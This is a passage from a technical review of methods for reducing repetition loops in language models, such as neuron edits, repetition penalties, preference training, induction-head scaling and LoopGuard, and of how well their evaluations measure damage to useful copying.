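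The repeated "none" entries are a sensible use of repetition, but the detector classed them as a soft loop. Lazaridis and colleagues corrected for this by hand in their long-output results. The 31B figures for the original prompts include five soft loops on the constellation list, and some of those could be the same check. If so, the table overstates the benefit of the edit, because it counts some legitimate repetition as loops that the edit stopped.

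### From exact loops to endless self-correction

The two larger models often failed in another way when allowed longer outputs. When asked to list the episodes of *The Wire*, for example, a model that can't recall a title may generate a guess, reject it and repeat this for thousands of tokens. One output includes the words "I am looping" and then continues to loop.

Lazaridis and colleagues ran the three prompts most prone to this with reasoning on and limits of 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. They also tried a mild repetition penalty of 1.15. Each row of the table covers 48 outputs.

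| Model and setting | Tight or soft loop | Endless self-correction | Ended naturally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26B, unaltered | 17 | 17 | 14 |
| 26B, edited | 10 | 29 | 9 |
| 26B, unaltered, with penalty | 13 | 6 | 29 |
| 26B, edited, with penalty | 14 | 2 | 32 |
| 31B, unaltered | 26 | 6 | 16 |
| 31B, edited | 12 | 26 | 10 |
| 31B, unaltered, with penalty | 13 | 17 | 18 |
| 31B, edited, with penalty | 7 | 19 | 22 |

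The last figure includes two outputs that the detector flagged as loops although they ended naturally.

The edit to 31B cut the number of loops from 26 to 12, but the model also finished fewer answers. In most cases where it would have looped, it corrected itself endlessly instead, which wastes just as many tokens and still leaves the user without a list. This makes sense if the underlying problem is a missing fact, because removing neurons cannot supply an episode title.

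The penalty did more than the edit to help the models finish. In the 26B model, the penalty alone doubled the number of natural endings, and adding the edit gained only three more. In the 31B model, the penalty alone made little difference, and combining it with the edit worked best. A natural ending doesn't mean the answer is right, because a model can stop after listing wrong titles.

### Benchmarks with room for a hidden loss

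Lazaridis and colleagues ran six benchmarks while choosing the edits, with reasoning on and off, but excluded MMLU because its 16-token limit cut off the models' answers. On the other five, scores stayed within about 1 point of the unaltered model in 31B, and changed by −1 to +2 points in E4B and −1 to +1.6 in 26B. E2B's worst result was a loss of 0.7 points on IFEval.

These scores suggest that the edits did no large, general damage. But E2B's benchmark results were used to select the edit, so a favourable result there partly reflects that selection. HellaSwag, WinoGrande and BoolQ provide better evidence because they were not used in the selection. Each was run with 500 questions and reasoning off. Across the four models, scores changed by between -3.4 and +4.0 points. Every 95% interval included zero, which Lazaridis and colleagues describe as no measurable shift, with limited precision.

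The precision is easy to work out with the formulas that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, sets out for comparing two models. Take 500 questions per model and an accuracy near 80%:

standard error of one score = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 0.018

standard error of the difference = √(0.018² + 0.018²) ≈ 0.025

95% interval = ±1.96 × 0.025 ≈ ±0.05

So the interval extends about 5 points on either side of the measured difference. A measured loss of 3 points would have an interval from −8 to +2, so it couldn't be distinguished from no change. If the true loss were 3 points, a test of this size would detect it only about one time in five.

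Detecting a true 1-point loss 80% of the time, with a 5% rate of false alarms, would require

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.16 + 0.16) / 0.01² ≈ 25,000

questions for each model, where 0.16 is 0.8 × 0.2. This is about 50 times as many as Lazaridis and colleagues used. The problem is a common one. As *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such comparisons, points out, a 2-point gap is often within the noise even with a few thousand questions.

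Comparing the two versions' answers question by question, as Miller recommends, would reduce the number of questions needed. The calculation above treats the two sets of answers as unrelated, but both versions of the model answered the same questions, and a model with three altered neurons will probably get most of the same ones right. If the two versions have equally variable scores with a correlation of *r*, the number of questions needed is multiplied by 1 − *r*. A correlation of 0.9 would reduce it from 25,000 to 2,500.

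The largest loss was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where E2B went from 404 correct answers to 387. The published interval for the change, from −8.4 to +1.6 points, treats the two runs as independent. A net loss of 17 would be more than chance should produce if the edit changed whether about 60 answers were correct, but it could easily be chance if the edit changed about 100. The totals don't show how many changed, but the answers to individual questions would, without running the models again.

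A non-significant difference is also not evidence that nothing changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter test, which sets in advance the largest change that would count as negligible and checks whether the result stays within that limit. If the limit were a loss of 2 points, 11 of the 12 comparisons on the three further benchmarks would fail, because their intervals extend beyond it. The edits may have done no damage, but these comparisons can't rule it out.

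### The missing tests of examples and copying

The clearest sign that the edits preserved ability is that the models could still list the U.S. states. Of 128 outputs from the unaltered and edited models combined, 127 named all 50 states and the other missed two. This test helps detect edits that prevent loops only by cutting lists short. But the models recalled the states from training, so the test doesn't measure whether they can still copy names from a prompt.

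Lazaridis and colleagues ran the benchmarks with the Inspect evaluation framework, so some prompts may have included worked examples. Inspect's companion collection of tasks puts ten examples in each GSM8K prompt and five in each WinoGrande prompt by default, according to Inspect Evals' *GSM8K* and Inspect Evals' *WINOGRANDE*. Even with those defaults, the scores would not measure few-shot learning, because there are no scores without examples to compare them with. A model could also ignore the examples and still solve the problems. When researchers removed induction heads, performance fell most on tasks with arbitrary labels such as "Foo" and "Bar", and none of the benchmarks here resembles those tasks.

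IFEval comes a little closer to testing useful repetition. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes its roughly 500 prompts, which contain 25 types of instruction that a program can check, such as writing more than 400 words or mentioning a keyword at least three times. A drop on the keyword instructions might indicate that an edit had made the model less likely to repeat itself, but a score combined across all the types would largely hide it.

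So neither these edits nor the middle-layer removal that Doan and colleagues recommend has been tested directly for its effect on exact copying. Such a test would be simple for the edits, since the edited weights are fixed. Researchers could give each model a page of random order numbers before and after the edit and ask it to repeat them exactly.

### A strong repetition penalty corrupts code

Lazaridis and colleagues tested one kind of useful repetition, the reuse of commands and names in a long program. They asked E4B for the same Rust program 30 times at each of three penalty settings. The invented `writable!` command came from this test.

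With the strongest penalty, 1.30, the unaltered model wrote 22 programs that ran to the length limit. At least 20 of those contained invented commands or other code that could not compile, and the other two were borderline. With a penalty of 1.15 or none, all 30 programs either ended before the length limit or were still coherent when they reached it.

The way the penalty is applied may explain why the damage appears so suddenly. If a token has already appeared and its score is positive, the score is divided by the same penalty however often the token has appeared. Suppose the correct command has already appeared and has a score of 10, while an invented one has not appeared and has a score of 8. A penalty of 1.15 reduces the correct command's score to 8.7, which is still higher. A penalty of 1.30 reduces it to 7.7, below the invented command's score. Lazaridis and colleagues offer this kind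 of reordering as an interpretation, because they did not measure the gaps between the scores.

The larger 31B model wrote clean code at every setting, perhaps because its correct tokens outscore the alternatives by a wider margin. The effect depends on the model, and probably on the prompt. Lazaridis and colleagues warn that a setting of 1.15 could cause problems on other tasks, because they tried only one programming task.

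With its three neurons zeroed, E4B passed all 30 times both with no penalty and with a penalty of 1.15. This is the best evidence that one of the edits leaves useful repetition intact, and it favours the edit over a strong penalty. However, the model has just made up most of the names in a program, and a reviewer looking for broken code could miss a variable whose name had changed.

### Preference training works until it goes too far

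The other alternative is Antidoom, a training method that changes many more weights and targets the token at which a loop begins. Liquid AI, which develops the LFM models, described it in *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, published in July 2026.

1. The model answers prompts that tend to cause loops, and a detector finds any passage that repeats at least four times over at least 60 characters.
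2. The first token of the first repeat becomes the "rejected" token. Up to 20 plausible alternatives from the model's own predictions become the "chosen" ones.
3. Training raises the chosen tokens above the rejected one at that position, while a penalty keeps the scores of all other tokens close to their original values.

The third step is final token preference optimization, or FTPO. Common words such as "the", "So" and "Wait" often begin loops. Liquid AI limits how often these words appear as rejected tokens, because suppressing them too much harms reasoning. The company reports that loops in Qwen3.5-4B fell from 22.9% of outputs to 1%. It also warns that overtraining is easy and often creates new loops.

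Lazaridis and colleagues tested the method on the same model, with 400 prompts not used in training. They stopped one training run early, when the chosen tokens were winning in 40% of the training samples, and ran another for a full epoch (one pass through the training data). They also tested their own edit, which reversed 100 neurons in layer 12. The table gives the number of loops counted by each team's detector and the percentage scores on three benchmarks.

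| Version of Qwen3.5-4B | Loops, Lazaridis detector | Loops, Liquid AI detector | GSM8K | BoolQ | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 74 | 181 | 88.2 | 77.8 | 80.4 |
| 100 neurons reversed | 42 | 104 | 95.2 | 84.2 | 86.6 |
| FTPO, stopped early | 0 | 0 | 89.8 | 87.0 | 83.8 |
| FTPO, full epoch | 23 | 26 | 15.4 | 55.4 | 31.0 |

On this model, stopping training early clearly worked better than editing 100 neurons. It removed every detected loop with no sign of damage on the benchmarks. The edit stopped 56 of the 74 loops found by one detector but started 24 new ones, and it stopped 111 of the 181 found by the other but started 34, so both totals fell by less than half.

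The full epoch severely damaged six of the benchmarks. The model scored 31% on WinoGrande, well below the 50% expected from guessing between two answers, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. The two training runs differed only in when they stopped. A developer who only counted loops would have missed the damage from the full epoch, because the model looped less than the original by either detector.

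The gains in the other rows also make the earlier benchmark evidence harder to interpret. Reversing 100 neurons raised the GSM8K score by 7 points, probably without teaching the model any mathematics. Liquid AI attributes the gains in its own tests to the model reaching answers that loops had prevented. If that also happened here, a gain from fewer loops could offset a real loss elsewhere and leave the score unchanged after an edit. Comparing the two versions only on questions where neither looped would help separate these effects.

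Removing a loop did not always produce a finished answer. Of the 181 outputs that had looped by Liquid AI's definition, 68 ended naturally after the early-stopped training. The other 113 still reached the token limit, either because the answer needed more tokens or because the model kept correcting itself.

Preference training also failed on E4B, one of the Gemma models. Lazaridis and colleagues collected only about 2,000 training samples from it, compared with 20,000 from Qwen before filtering. On the held-out lists, E4B looped 18 times in 96 outputs both before and after training, because four loops disappeared and four new ones appeared. Zeroing three neurons had reduced the count from 18 to two.

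## Do weaker or temporary interventions cost less?

Weaker and temporary interventions probably do less damage than permanent removal, but no published study has tested either kind on exact copying. Scaling down the induction heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct barely changed its perplexity, but on a task that required 512 repetitions, the altered model seems to have stopped after about 119. LoopGuard, which does nothing until it detects a loop, cut the rate of looping by more than 90 percentage points in two small models. Once triggered, it can delete most of a long prompt from the model's working memory, and its developers did not check whether it also triggers on useful repetition.

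### Scaling induction heads down as the text grows

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*, proposed the account, mentioned earlier, in which induction heads drown out the other heads during a loop. They call this dominance "toxicity" and define it as proportional to

‖*l*_ind‖ / (‖*l*_ind‖ + ‖*l*_other‖)

where *l*_ind is the vector of scores that induction heads add to the possible next tokens, *l*_other is the same for all other heads, and the bars denote a vector's length. They count a ratio of 0.65 or more as toxic. The lead author withdrew the paper in December 2025, with the comment that it needed to be refined, so its results deserve less weight than most of the others here.

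In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ratio rose sharply when the model had to repeat something 512 times and stayed fairly low on two question-answering benchmarks. But Wang and colleagues tracked it over only 512 new tokens, so the task had called for most or all of the repetition they measured. A high ratio therefore doesn't show whether the model is stuck in a loop or copying usefully.

Their remedy divides the output of each induction head by log(*t* + *c*), where *t* is the number of tokens generated so far and *c* is a constant, usually 2. If the ratio was 0.65 at the 100th token, it would fall to about 0.29 under their formula. This assumes that no other component changes in response, but copy-suppression heads, for example, would have less copying to suppress.

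They compared this rule with dividing by *t* and with halving the output. The multipliers in the table follow from the formulas, using natural logarithms, and the last two columns show their results.

| Rule | Multiplier at token 1 | At token 10 | At token 100 | Repetitions reached, out of 512 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scaling | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | no figure | 2.21 |
| Divide by log(*t* + 2) | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 118.9 | 2.25 |
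| Divide by *t* | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 186.7 | 2.27 |
| Halve | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | no figure | 2.31 |

The paper states that the logarithmic rule let the model follow requested counts accurately up to 512, whereas the unaltered model repeated without control. The figure of 118.9 contradicts this. If it is the number of repetitions reached, as its label suggests, the model stopped less than a quarter of the way to 512. It would then have lost useful copying, since the task required the missing repetitions. Halving the heads' output failed to control repetition, which is less surprising given that the logarithmic rule cuts their output by more than half from the sixth token onwards.

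Perplexity hardly changed under any rule, but it seems to be a poor measure of what the heads contribute. Dividing by *t* leaves an induction head with 1% of its output at the 100th token, yet it raised perplexity less than halving the output did. Wang and colleagues also measured perplexity on text that the model generated, which may not have contained anything to copy.

The paper reports no scores for in-context learning, but it states that *c* = 10 harms this ability and *c* = 2 does not. It also lists weaker in-context learning as a possible drawback of the method. The difference between the two settings is plausible for few-shot labels, because the heads start at 42% of their normal output with *c* = 10 and at 91% with *c* = 2. But one-word labels would be too easy a test, because the answer comes at the first token, where the heads are almost intact with *c* = 2. A long quotation near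 the end of an answer would be much harder.

### What halving does to a copied token

A toy calculation shows how a partial reduction can be harmless or ruinous, depending on how the software picks tokens. The numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose the correct token would have a probability of 0.05 without induction, and induction adds *a* to its score before the model converts scores into probabilities. The new probability is

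*p* = 0.05*e*^*a* / (0.95 + 0.05*e*^*a*)

With *a* = 7, this gives about 0.98. Halving the addition to 3.5 gives about 0.64.

This change makes no difference under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token. A token with a probability of 0.64 is still the most likely one, so the model copies it. If the software instead samples tokens at random according to their probabilities, the chance of copying 20 such tokens in a row falls from about 0.71 (the unrounded per-token probability, about 0.98, to the power of 20) to about 0.0001. A user who tested the model with greedy decoding could conclude that halving was safe, and then find that the model garbled nearly every long code when sampling was on.

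The same arithmetic applies to a loop. If the repeated token has the same scores, halving the heads' strength leaves the loop running under greedy decoding but almost certainly breaks it within 20 tokens under sampling. Weakening the heads helps only if loops depend on them more than useful copying does, or if it happens when the model has nothing to copy.

The logarithmic rule goes well beyond halving. In this example, the correct token's probability would fall below 0.5 at the ninth generated token and to about 0.19 at the hundredth. By then, even greedy decoding might choose a different token.

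### Waiting for a loop and then deleting it from memory

LoopGuard changes what the model can attend to instead of changing its attention heads. As a model writes, it caches the keys and values of earlier tokens so that it doesn't have to recompute them. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) found that some heads lock onto the repeated text at the end of this cache, and each repetition adds more of this text for them to attend to. The method removes the repeated text from the cache in four steps.

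1. The software checks the last 256 tokens for three warning signs. Fewer than 20% of the tokens are distinct, the text compresses to less than 12% of its size, or the model has been over 90% sure of its top choice for about six tokens in a row. At least two signs must be present.
2. It also requires evidence that the repetition is persisting. Either almost nothing new has appeared for several steps, or the end of the text keeps matching what came just before it.
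3. It never acts in the first 64 generated tokens, or within 32 tokens of its last intervention.
4. When it does act, it deletes the repeated text from the cache. It keeps the first 32 tokens, an evenly spaced sample of the older text and some of the recent text that was not part of the loop, up to 1,024 tokens in all. If the loop soon returns, it keeps less of the recent text.

The tests used 500 long prompts designed to cause loops. Of these, 300 asked for a JSON list of the people, places and organizations in a news transcript. The other 200 told the model to interpret a story, correct itself, expand on the result and start again. The table gives the percentage of outputs that looped under greedy decoding. StreamingLLM and H2O are existing ways to save memory. StreamingLLM keeps the opening tokens and the most recent ones, and H2O keeps the tokens that have received the most attention.

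| Prompts and model | Full cache | StreamingLLM | H2O | LoopGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON lists, Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.3 |
| JSON lists, Llama-3.2-1B | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.7 |
| Endless revision, Qwen3-1.7B | 93.5 | 97.2 | 99.8 | 2.7 |
| Endless revision, Llama-3.2-1B | 94.7 | 98.4 | 100 | 2.3 |

The effect is far larger than that of any head or neuron removal covered so far, though it was measured on prompts chosen because they cause loops. The other two methods also discard most of the context, so shrinking the cache is not enough to stop a loop. Timing also matters, since a version that pruned throughout, without waiting for signs of a loop, still looped in 79.8% of cases.

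The measure favours LoopGuard somewhat. An output counted as a loop only if it ran to at least 2,480 of the 2,500 tokens allowed and fell below the same diversity and compression thresholds that trigger LoopGuard. An answer that looped for 1,000 tokens and then ended would not count. Still, average length fell from about 2,400–2,500 tokens to 1,300–1,500, and about half the tokens in each output were now distinct, so the definition alone doesn't explain the improvement. Most outputs needed three to five interventions, which suggests that the models repeatedly began to loop again.

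### What the tests could not detect

The JSON task could have shown whether the guard harms useful copying, because the model has to copy names from the transcript, but Xu and colleagues did not score whether the lists were correct. There is reason to expect errors, because these prompts averaged 3,853 tokens and an intervention that leaves at most 1,024 must discard at least 73% of an average prompt. An evenly spaced sample might keep only one or two tokens of a six-token order number. The remaining tokens may carry some information about their neighbours, but an induction head needs the exact token that comes next.

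The revision prompts have a different problem, because they instruct the model to repeat the procedure forever. A model that stops after 1,400 tokens has probably given a better answer, but it has also disobeyed the prompt, and the score counts stopping as a success.

Xu and colleagues tested general ability with questions that require combining facts from several documents. LoopGuard scored 53.61 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, scored here out of 100. The full cache scored 50.49, H2O 33.73 and StreamingLLM 21.05. Xu and colleagues conclude that the pruning does not harm reasoning and may help by removing distractions.

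But the questions hardly test that pruning. They come from *LongBench* (2023), a set of long-document tasks, and the standard prompt for this task calls for only the answer. Such a reply should end well before the 64th token, the earliest point at which LoopGuard can act. If LoopGuard never acted, its score should have matched the full cache's, so something else probably explains the gain of about 3 points. One possible explanation is that the 1,024-token limit applied while the model was still processing the documents.

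### Repetition that looks like a loop

None of LoopGuard's tests required a refrain, a table with many identical cells or other output that should repeat. Such a table could trigger its warning signs. If each row takes 16 tokens and 14 of them are the same in every row, the last 256 tokens hold 16 rows and at most 14 + (16 × 2) = 46 distinct tokens, or 18%, which is below the 20% threshold. The 14 fixed tokens are also easy to predict, so the confidence sign would probably appear too.

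The persistence check might keep the method from interrupting this table, because each row contains something new. It would be less likely to protect a song whose chorus repeats word for word or a column of 50 zeros. Xu and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that ordinary formatting can make a model very confident. When they used confidence as the only warning sign, 21.2% of interventions came early in the text, compared with 1.7% for the full method. But every output in this comparison looped without the guard, so they could not measure how often the method interrupts an answer that would not have looped.

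Human readers distinguish looping from legitimate lists partly by checking whether the list ends. *Right On Q* (2026), which studies reasoning errors in compressed models, tells its labellers to count a response as looping if a unit repeats about eight times in a row or the stuck text runs for about 1,000 characters. The rules exempt a table or list that covers distinct cases and then stops, but not one that counts upward without end. Software that has to act during generation can't apply this exemption at the tenth row, because the rest of the list hasn't been generated yet.

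A stricter detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more loops. Lazaridis and colleagues checked both their own detector and Liquid AI's against human readers. Liquid AI's raised one false alarm, on a long run of separator characters, compared with five for theirs. But it caught only 26 of the repetitive outputs, while theirs caught 36. Most of the loops Liquid AI's detector missed were lists stuck on one entry with changing numbers.

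Predicting a loop before any text repeats is harder still. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026) cites earlier results in which an alarm caught 64% to 76% of loops in advance but also went off in 24% to 34% of outputs without one. The test sets had equal numbers of outputs with and without loops. If only 1% of real outputs looped, even an alarm with the best of these rates (76% and 24%) would give 76 correct alarms and 2,376 false ones in 10,000 outputs.

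*Circular Reasoning* (2026) tries to limit false alarms in reasoning models by intervening only when a warning persists for several steps and exceeds a threshold calibrated on 50 normal outputs per model. This calibration protects tables and refrains only if those outputs include some.

### Making a false alarm cheap

A false alarm does less damage if the response to it is reversible. *CAST* (2026), a system that captions television programmes, flags a phrase only after at least six immediate repeats, so it doesn't flag a speaker who says "no no no". In one run, it flagged 55 of 9,001 segments. The system transcribes each flagged segment again from the original audio, with some randomness to help it escape a loop. If the speaker really did repeat the phrase that many times, the second attempt can still get it right.

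A text model can do something similar by discarding the repeated passage and trying again with its prompt intact. Zhang and colleagues' WSC method comes close. It uses a small classifier to detect useless repetition in a reasoning model's internal activations, cuts the text off after two long or five short repetitive chunks, and adds a phrase such as "Let me reconsider" to restart the reasoning. A mistaken cut could still spoil a table, but the model would still have the source text to copy from.

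### Harm from length and harm from an alarm

The logarithmic rule leaves the prompt and all the other heads untouched, but like a permanent edit or a repetition penalty, it weakens induction in every answer, whether or not there is a loop. The risk grows with the length of the reply, so an order number in the first sentence is much safer than the same number on the fifth page.

LoopGuard leaves every head at full strength. If its cache limit applies only after it detects a loop, it should not change the answer when it detects none. That makes it the safer choice for short replies and ordinary prose. In long, repetitive documents, however, a false detection can delete the source text from the cache while the model is still copying it. A correct detection can do the same if the model loops once and still has names or numbers to quote.

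Neither team tried combining the two methods, which might avoid both problems. Software could weaken the induction heads only after an alarm and restore them once the text stops repeating, while keeping the prompt in the cache throughout.
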